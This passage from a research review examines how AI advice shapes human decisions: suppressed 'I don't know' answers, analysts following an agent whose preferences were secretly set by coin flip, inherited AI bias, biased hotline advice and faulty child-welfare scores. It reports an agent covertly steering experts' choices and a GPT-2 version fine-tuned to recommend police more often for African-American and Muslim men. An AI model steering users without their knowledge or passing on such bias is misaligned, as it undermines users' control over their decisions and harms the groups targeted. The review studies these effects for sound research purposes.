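This experiment probably understates the harm from omissions. The answer grid listed every treatment, whatever the AI had suggested, so physicians only had to recognise the best one. The physician with the torsion patient has no such grid and must think of the diagnosis herself.

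### When "I don't know" disappears

Declining to answer is also an option, but an AI that answers every question never suggests it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people who can consult such an AI stop declining. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people in total six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI. The advice was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions that the AI couldn't answer.

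The table shows how often people declined. In the rounds with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
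| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The effect was very large and occurred every time, even in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared without people asking for it.

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Without money at stake, 9.2% of their answers were correct, compared with 27.5% for people without the AI. Answering questions they would otherwise have declined cannot explain why they got fewer right. They must also have followed wrong advice on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, which is an ordinary commission error.

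In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Some of this gap may exist because people gave low ratings when they declined, and those without the AI declined more often. But even if people without the AI had rated every question they declined at 0, their average for the rest would have been only about 36.

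Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often, and those with the AI gave more correct answers. In the third and fourth experiments, this group also declined more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. Declining so rarely was costly under the payment rule. In the fourth experiment, the average person with the AI would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone without it.

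Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has had good experiences with AI may reasonably believe its answer, and so have no reason to say "I don't know". Several of the leading models the researchers checked answered most of the film questions correctly, so trusting a different AI would often have led participants to the right answer.

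The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, which may also have enlarged the effect. Some people without the AI may not have bothered to guess, while those with it could easily copy an answer. That explanation is weaker for the rounds with money at stake, where the effect was just as strong.

It is therefore unclear whether people stop considering the option of declining or remember it and see no need for it. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having the AI give the same wrong answer with a reminder that declining is allowed. If the reminder brought back many of the lost "I don't know" answers, people had probably stopped considering the option. If it made no difference, they more likely chose not to decline because they believed the AI.

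## Analysts working with AI agents on judgement calls

An AI agent can make judgement calls without its user knowing there was a choice to make. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by the AI developer Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that directs its own work, repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs the user's input. A person who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets a suggestion to weigh, whereas one who asks an agent to analyse a spreadsheet gets the result of many choices, including which rows to drop, what to measure and which statistical method to use. Several options may be defensible for each choice, but the user usually sees only the one the agent picked.

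Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, describe a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website, finds the price correct and tells the agent to buy. On arrival the class owes a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. Since the price was correct for the request as worded, checking it could not reveal the mistake, just as testing for appendicitis could not reveal ovarian torsion.

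The agent could have asked where the children lived, but an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth using. Anthropic says the difficulty is recognising which gaps the agent can fill by research and which depend on preferences that only the user can settle. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. Users therefore depend heavily on the agent to notice which choices need their input.

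### A trial that set the agent's preferences by coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

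According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The analysts had to estimate from observational data how much an advisory service had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, and then recommend expanding the service or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

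To reach the recommendation, the analysts had to make four analytical decisions. Turner's (2026) blog post about the trial, *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each.

| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
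| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

Both measures of productivity are valid, but they can give opposite results. If the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare may rise while yield per dollar falls. The comparison methods can also disagree. Difference-in-differences compares the change in productivity on enrolled farms with the change on other farms over the same period, while levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for known differences between them.

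For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance.

The coin flip makes this unusually clear evidence that the agent influenced the analysts. A random preference cannot reflect the data or the analysts' own views, so if their choices follow it, the agent must be the cause. The trial could show this influence without a group working unaided, which the Lahore trial needed but did not have.

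On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This slightly overstates the agent's influence, since some analysts would have chosen that option anyway. The trial's main estimate corrects for this: analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have changed if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option. In the remaining 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way and agreed with the agent half the time by chance, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86%.

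Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four estimates. The intervals below are rough calculations from their p-values.

| Effect of the agent's preference on | Estimate (percentage points) | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 | Lower end at least +29 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 | −1 to +35 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 | −5 to +51 |
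| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 | Lower end at least +21 |

The last row covers analysts who had already taken a position. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of them switched, compared with roughly 7% when it agreed. The agent's influence was therefore not limited to analysts without a position, though on 77% of the decisions it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side.

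The two middle estimates are not statistically significant, but they are too imprecise to show that the analysts kept control of the recommendation. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so there was much less data on recommendations. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the choice of measure and method affects whether the estimate clears the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This result is less secure than the registered ones, but it fits the way the analytical decisions feed into the recommendation.

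### How far the trial applies elsewhere

The researchers acknowledge several limits, according to KIberblick. They told the agent to take sides, which ordinary agents are not told to do. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The team also registered its plan only after 17 participants had started, which matters little for an effect of 72 points but more for the borderline results.

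Unfamiliarity with farming may matter most. An agronomist used to debating yield per hectare would probably have had an opinion before the agent offered one. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 people is only big enough to detect large differences between such groups.

Telling an agent to take sides is closer to normal use than it seems. When the researchers ran an agent without that instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent can therefore choose very consistently, even if it argues for its choices less insistently.

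An agent's path may also depend on how the user frames the task. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the conclusions of an agent running GLM-5.2 depended on whether the framing fitted prior expectations. The gap between the two framings was 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 when the prompt specified which causal effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the variables measured after the exposure. By contrast, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two agents whose estimates barely changed when the prompt gave them an anti-immigration belief, although human researchers' estimates had shifted with their own attitudes. Users therefore can't assume that an agent is neutral or that it shares their leanings.

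People do not always follow an AI that they find convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. The result probably differs from the one for weighting farms because most people already have some idea of how generous they want to be, while few have a settled view on how to weight farms.

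The analysts also had good reason to value the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An analyst who ignored the agent to stay independent might have made a serious mistake.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, and they completed less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker skills may partly explain the invalid solutions.

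### Seeing one analysis out of many

In Anthropic's trial, the agent argued for its choices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether a single result can mislead people even when no one argues for it. Their study borrows from multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible combinations of analytical choices and look at how much the results vary. Some of the results can contradict each other.

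The 48 participants stated their belief about a question, saw one or more AI-generated analyses of relevant data, and then stated their belief again. In the baseline condition, they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen because its result was extreme. In the other conditions, they saw several analyses that made different choices at the same decision points. The researchers used weight of advice to measure how strongly people relied on extreme results.

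In a hypothetical example, a participant thinks that a training course raises wages by 2%. Nine reasonable analyses give effects from −1% to 9%, with a median of 3%. If she sees only the 9% result and raises her estimate to 7%, she has read nothing false, but she has treated the highest of the nine results as representative of them all.

People who saw a single analysis with an extreme result moved towards that result. Those who saw several analyses relied less on extreme results and finished closer to the median. When the researchers asked what they would try next, participants rarely proposed a specific alternative to the AI's choices. They stayed with the decisions they had been shown, much as the physicians in Harada's study took their answers from the AI's list.

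The median of the nine analyses is a convenient benchmark, but it isn't necessarily the right answer. If one analysis is clearly the best, a reader should move all the way to its result rather than settle near the median. The benchmark makes most sense for people with no grounds for preferring one analysis, which probably describes many of the participants. The baseline was also deliberately a bad case. An agent that happened to take a typical path would leave its user near the median even without showing alternatives.

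Participants reported more mental load when they saw several paths than when they saw one. Intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material, and extraneous load, which comes from the way it is presented, both increased. Germane load, the useful effort of making sense of the material, increased slightly.

Most of the benefits and costs of extra paths levelled off between three paths and nine, and participants reported slightly more of the useful kind of effort with three than with nine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider a small sample a promising middle ground. How well it works must depend on which three paths the agent shows, because three analyses that differ only in trivial ways would make a fragile result look solid.

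### Choices buried in an explanation

A user could in principle find the agent's choices by reading its account of what it did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming experience. The participants read AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company and listed any shortcomings.

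The conditions favoured careful reading. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it, and the top three earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. The researchers had checked that the explanations described the code faithfully, so a participant who understood them had the information needed to criticise the method.

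The participants still missed a great deal. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. They were better at spotting faulty logic than omissions. When asked to judge an explanation of sudden sales peaks, most did not notice that it ignored holidays, which anyone in marketing knows affect sales. In another task, the AI looked for the best level of advertising and other factors but considered only levels the company had already tried. None of the ten participants objected, although spending more than before is an obvious idea.

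Virk and Liu suggested two explanations for this. The choices might be hard to see in a block of prose, or readers might see them but fail to imagine alternatives. In a second survey, 18 people each judged four analyses laid out in separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step.

The clearer layout helped mainly with one simple flaw. The AI had to predict sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine readers caught this with the steps laid out, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the layout also showed alternative methods, only four of nine caught it. The difference between eight and four could easily be chance in groups this small, but the extra text may have distracted readers from the mistake.

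On four of the eight tasks, readers who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, which were often too technical for the readers to judge. The lists may have reminded readers that someone had made a choice at each step, and so encouraged them to read more critically. On three other tasks, where the alternatives were technical and the flaws were simple, people did better with the layout alone.

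The path-map study found a more consistent benefit, perhaps because the map showed what each path led to. Learning that another statistical model would halve the sales forecast is more useful to a marketing manager than learning that the model is "more robust to outliers".

### Deference when no answer is wrong

Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance usually assumes each decision has a right answer. The four analytical decisions in their study had no right answer. An analyst who chose yield per hectare because the agent favoured it did not go against any fact she had, so she did not make a commission error or, under Jovchevski's strict definition, show automation bias.

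She arguably did nothing wrong. She had to pick one of two defensible options, had no strong view and was short of time. Taking a competent assistant's suggestion is a sensible way to break a tie, and nobody would have accused her of bias if she had tossed a coin instead.

That argument works only if the choice doesn't matter much or nobody has information that would settle it. Whether yield per hectare or yield per dollar is the better measure depends on whether the cooperative is shorter of land or money, and its board would know. Both measures are defensible in general, but one may be wrong for this client, like the ticket price for the teacher's class. An analyst who follows the agent without asking the board misses the chance to find out.

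Deference can also make agreement between analysts weaker evidence. Suppose ten teams study the same advisory service and all recommend expanding it. If each team made its own analytical choices, their agreement would be evidence that the conclusion holds across different methods. If all ten used an agent that makes the same choices 90% of the time, they may have run nearly the same analysis ten times. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI.

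The worst outcome is a report that presents a fragile conclusion as a firm one. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. An analyst could meet that standard and still agree with the agent on every decision, so it is a better test of her judgement than counting how often she agreed.

One of the four registered estimates involves something like a wrong answer. An analyst who recommended expanding the service because the agent favoured expansion, even though the analyst's own estimate supported ending it, would be acting against contrary information. The estimated effect was 23 points (p = 0.110), so the trial does not establish whether the agent caused this more familiar kind of error.

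### Being persuaded and not noticing

An analyst can follow an agent because its argument convinced her or because she never realised there was a decision to make. The 60% who abandoned a position when the agent disagreed must have known they had a choice, so pointing out the other option would have told them nothing new. They may have found the agent's argument good, or yielded to avoid a dispute.

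Much of the other evidence looks more like people failing to notice other options. On 39% of the decisions in Anthropic's trial, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently, so an analyst who did not already know the other option could have missed it. The AI never gave Virk and Liu's readers a reason to ignore higher advertising budgets, so it cannot have persuaded them to do so.

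The analysts' own accounts are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately, but a person can remember measuring yield per hectare without having considered another measure. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. That could mean that the arguments had persuaded them, or that they had gone along with the agent and reused its arguments when they had to write a justification.

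Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because the researchers had asked for reasons, and a good argument for yield per hectare is equally good whoever thought of it. People also rarely credit a colleague who persuaded them to use a statistical method.

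But experts can also be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' judgments as much as the students'. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgment. Similarly, a client may be unable to tell from an analyst's written reasons whether the analyst weighed both options or saw only one.

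## Experiments with systematically biased AI advice

The planted errors in the Lahore trial were unrelated to each other, so a physician who recognized that the suggestion of ALS was wrong learned nothing that would help her with the next case. Many real systems instead get the same kind of case wrong every time, for example because they were trained on records that contain the same mistake.

When an AI randomly overrates some patients' risk and underrates others', the errors partly cancel out and a hospital's totals stay roughly right. If it underrates the risk of every patient of one kind, it pushes all its users in the same direction. A physician who compares her decisions with her colleagues' may then miss the error because their decisions agree with hers.

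People can also learn a pattern in the AI's advice. This may help, since a physician who notices that the AI always underrates one kind of patient can correct for it each time. But she may instead take the AI's answers as a guide to what such patients look like, and go on making the same error without the AI.

### Errors that outlast the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people adopt an AI's error, using an invented disease and a simple test for it. Participants saw pictures of tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For some participants, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient was ill, and for the rest, a majority of light cells did. Participants had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before they could start.

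The AI's advice was a label above the picture, "positive" or "negative". In the first experiment, the label was right for 50 of 60 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers kept these ten out of the first ten trials so that participants would first see the AI perform well. Participants could check the labels against the picture. The 84 psychology students working without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten samples, while the 85 students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21.

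In the second experiment, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 samples and showed everyone another 25. People who had used the AI then made fewer errors on the critical samples than before, but still more than three times as many as people who had never had it. In the third experiment, half of the participants started with the AI and half started without it. Those who started with the AI barely improved when they later worked without it.

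Two later studies found the same effect. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) gave the task to 86 medical students, who might have taken a diagnosis more seriously. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) moved the AI's error to samples with 60% dark cells, so the effect probably wasn't due to a peculiarity of the original samples. The 2026 figures below exclude AI users who had read a warning about AI errors.

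The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Participants | AI users, AI on | Unaided group, same phase | AI users, AI off | Unaided group, same phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 2023 (second experiment) | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| Online, 2023 (third experiment) | 37% | 7% | 33% | – |
| Medical students, 2025 | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Online, 2026 (third experiment) | 35% | 4% | 24% | 6% |

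The last cell for the third experiment of 2023 is empty because the comparison group had the AI by then. That group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% when it started getting the AI's advice, so practising on 40 samples without help did not visibly protect it from the AI's errors.

Participants differed widely. The standard deviations for AI users in 2023 were about as large as the averages, which suggests that some participants copied most of the wrong labels while many others copied few or none.

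The unaided phase also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Former AI users tended to classify these as the AI had classified the critical samples. The medical students did so 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the unaided group. In the two online experiments of 2023, the figures were 58% versus 43% in one and 74% versus 53% in the other.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on labels, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Slow readjustment would explain why errors fell in some of the experiments, but it does not easily explain the errors on evenly mixed samples. A person who isn't looking carefully should get these samples wrong in both directions, whereas people who had used the AI tended towards its answer.

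The medical students also had some reason to learn from the AI. They received no feedback on their answers, so its labels were their only sign of whether they were judging the samples correctly. A student who saw "positive" above a sample that looked mostly light might have concluded that she had misjudged it. Physicians sometimes get better feedback, such as a biopsy result, and might unlearn the error sooner.

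It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Vicente and Matute write of a long-term influence, but participants began the unaided phase soon after the AI's advice stopped, and the whole 2026 task took about 13 minutes. None of these experiments tested people the next day. Another research group found some support for the effect itself. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found on several tasks that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves.

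The effect of accurate advice may also persist after people stop using the AI. On the samples that the AI had classified correctly, the medical students who had used it made almost no errors afterwards, compared with 2% in the unaided group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test appears to treat each student's many answers as independent, so the benefit is less certain than the p-value suggests. The task was also easy, which left little room for improvement.

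After the third experiment of 2023, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Even if the rest had copied every wrong label, they would account for only about half of the participants' errors. Many people who noticed mistakes must therefore also have followed wrong labels, although some may have noticed only late in the task. In the 2026 experiment, AI users who got no warning but noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at 19.3% on average, close to the true 16.7%, but knowing the rate would not have told them which cases the AI got wrong.

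### Advice biased against groups of people

Systematic errors that disadvantage a particular group of people are a form of discrimination. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, studied this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

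The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Any consistent difference between these groups in how often participants called the police was therefore a bias.

Some participants decided without AI. Others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version suggested calling the police equally often for all groups, while the other suggested it much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Further training on just 2,000 short sentences produced the biased version. The advice was either prescriptive, telling participants they should call for police help, or descriptive, flagging the call for a risk of violence.

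The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means race or religion made no difference. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of comparable African-American men.

| Participants and group | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
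| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four values for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Participants showed no detectable bias of their own, so the bias in their decisions came from the AI, and clinicians were not clearly better at resisting it than non-experts. However, the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed prejudices that their method missed.

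The flags did not produce the same disparities, apparently because people ignored them. A recommendation from the biased model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.82, but the same model's flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). People who ignore flags also miss any useful information the flags contain.

Adam and colleagues are more hopeful about flags, because clinicians did respond to those from the unbiased model (1.57). They suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model implied. But the confidence intervals around 1.57 and 0.87 overlap, and non-experts showed no clear response to flags from either model, so there is only weak evidence for the ideal result, in which people use good flags and disregard bad ones.

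*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that descriptive advice leaves value judgments to the user but can still favour certain goals. For example, a hotline that flags a man's risk of violence but not his risk of self-harm directs attention towards the police before anyone has recommended calling them.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Participants in the hotline experiment passed on the AI's bias. People can also make biased decisions from unbiased advice by following it more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

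Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 out of 1,000 minority teachers and 100 out of 1,000 other teachers. If officials accept 60 of the wrong predictions about minority teachers and 40 of the others, their decisions are biased even though the algorithm's error rate is the same for both groups. If the algorithm is also biased and makes 200 such errors about minority teachers, officials who accept wrong predictions at the same rates as before will accept 120 of them, three times as many as for the other group.

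Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this idea alongside the hypothesis that people generally defer to algorithms. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert.

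The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. The data supported selective adherence but not a special deference to algorithms.

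As with the X-ray advice labelled as human or AI, finding no difference between the labels does not show that people checked the advice properly, because they may have neglected the contrary evidence under both.

The participants in these two experiments were ordinary citizens. For the third, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The civil servants did not favour the algorithm over the expert or show selective adherence.

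The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also have differed from citizens before the scandal, or the second experiment's result may have been partly due to chance. In this series, the evidence for selective adherence comes from a single experiment with citizens.

If participants in the hotline experiment had more readily followed the unbiased model's recommendations to call the police when the man was African-American or Muslim, the odds ratios in that column would be clearly above 1, but none is. However, people may be unusually careful when an experiment explicitly mentions race, which is one reason to also look at real decisions, such as those in child-welfare screening.

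### The same wrong grade from a colleague and from an AI

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no difference between algorithmic and human advice, but labelling advice as algorithmic or human may matter for some errors and not others. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this possibility with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the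 fair one.

| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers therefore corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the distance by 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

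The label made no clear difference for lenient grades, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis gives better evidence that the direction matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

Whether the proposed grade was attributed to an AI or a colleague mattered less than the teachers' general failure to correct it fully. The proposed grade was always 3 points off, and the checklist was enough to work out the fair one. When a harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own grades were still off by an average of 1.38 points, or 46% of the original error. When it was attributed to an AI, 53% of the error remained. For lenient grades, 64% remained with the colleague label and 60% with the AI label.

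Part of the remaining gap may reflect honest disagreement, since some teachers may not want to give any student a 2. The experiment had no comparison group that graded without seeing a proposed grade, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh grades stand mainly because they thought the AI was good at grading. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. The paper also reports that they rated the AI as less able than a colleague for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with greater confidence in the AI.

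People may instead be less suspicious of a machine's motives. They might think a colleague who grades too harshly dislikes the student or is having a bad day, but few people would suspect software of either. In the experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants thought a decision against them was fairer, and accepted it more readily, if an AI had made it. This fits the idea, though the participants were affected by the decisions rather than responsible for them. A student may therefore be less likely to complain about an unfairly low grade from an AI, which the teacher is also less likely to correct.

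The label's effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give a school no reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will be the best at catching an AI's mistakes.

### When human review corrects a biased system

In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the grading study, describes the standard reassurance that "a human will check the AI's work". How much this check helps depends on whether the alternative is the AI working alone or a person working alone. In the tissue experiments, people rejected about two thirds of the AI's wrong labels, so they made far fewer errors than the AI would have made alone. But people who had never used the AI made very few of these errors. A hospital may therefore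 reduce bias by putting a physician in charge of an automatic system, but it may introduce bias by giving the same system to a physician who already does well without it.

A reviewer can correct a wrong label if she has a clear standard and applies it before accepting the advice. There is such a standard for counting cells, but not for judging whether a distressed man might turn violent, where either decision can look reasonable in a single case. A participant who called the police for one African-American man could not tell from that call alone that she was treating African-American men differently. Detecting the bias requires comparing many decisions by group, which is more the organisation's job than the individual reviewer's.

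Reviewers who have worked with a biased system for a while may no longer be independent of it. If a hospital asks them to judge a set of cases without the AI and then uses their answers to measure the AI's accuracy, some of the AI's errors will look correct because the reviewers share them. If a developer uses the same answers to train the next version, that version may learn those errors as if they were human judgment. Physicians who have never used the system would be a safer comparison.

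To detect bias that reviewers add, an organization needs to record the AI's advice as well as the final decision. If the AI wrongly recommends calling the police equally often for two groups, but reviewers overrule it less often for one of them, the reviewers are the source of the disparity. With only the final decisions, the organization would see the same disparity but couldn't tell whether to fix the software or the review.

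## Evidence from systems in use

Even an organisation that records both the AI's advice and the final decision seldom knows what its staff would have decided alone. Suppose a hospital's physicians agree with 90 of an AI's 100 suggestions. The AI changed five decisions if they would have given 85 of those 90 answers anyway, but 40 if they would have given only 50, and the records would be the same in both cases. The records also rarely show which suggestions were wrong, because someone would have to go back and check.

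Experimenters get around this by planting errors and randomly choosing who sees them, which would be unethical with real reports of child abuse. But faulty software occasionally creates something close to that experiment by accident.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on county records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal courts. If the predicted risk that the authorities will remove a child from home is high enough, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

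After the launch, faulty database queries fed zeros into the software in place of some families' real data, so workers sometimes saw wrong scores, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their concern seems to have been justified, because the social workers who then visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for 15% of the others in that range.

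The workers could do this because they had other sources of information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's real history while the software was reading zeros. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

All of this could have happened without anyone noticing the fault. A worker who heard an alarming call and read a long file could have ordered an investigation regardless of the score. The fault may even have made this easier, because zeros distort a score most when they replace a lot of recorded information, and families with a lot on file are the ones whose files would most worry a careful reader.

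Before the software's launch, workers investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%, so it apparently influenced them. Yet among these high-risk cases, it made no difference how low the displayed score was. Workers investigated families whose score was more than 12 points too low as often as those with the mandatory label. If the score mattered in general but not for the families whose scores were too low, those families' cases were probably more obvious.

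The results for scores that were too high are less reassuring. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore resisted the wrong label to some extent, but still investigated these cases at a rate well above the 45% for all calls. Some of these families were probably just below the threshold and worth investigating anyway, but others may have faced an investigation because of a commission error.

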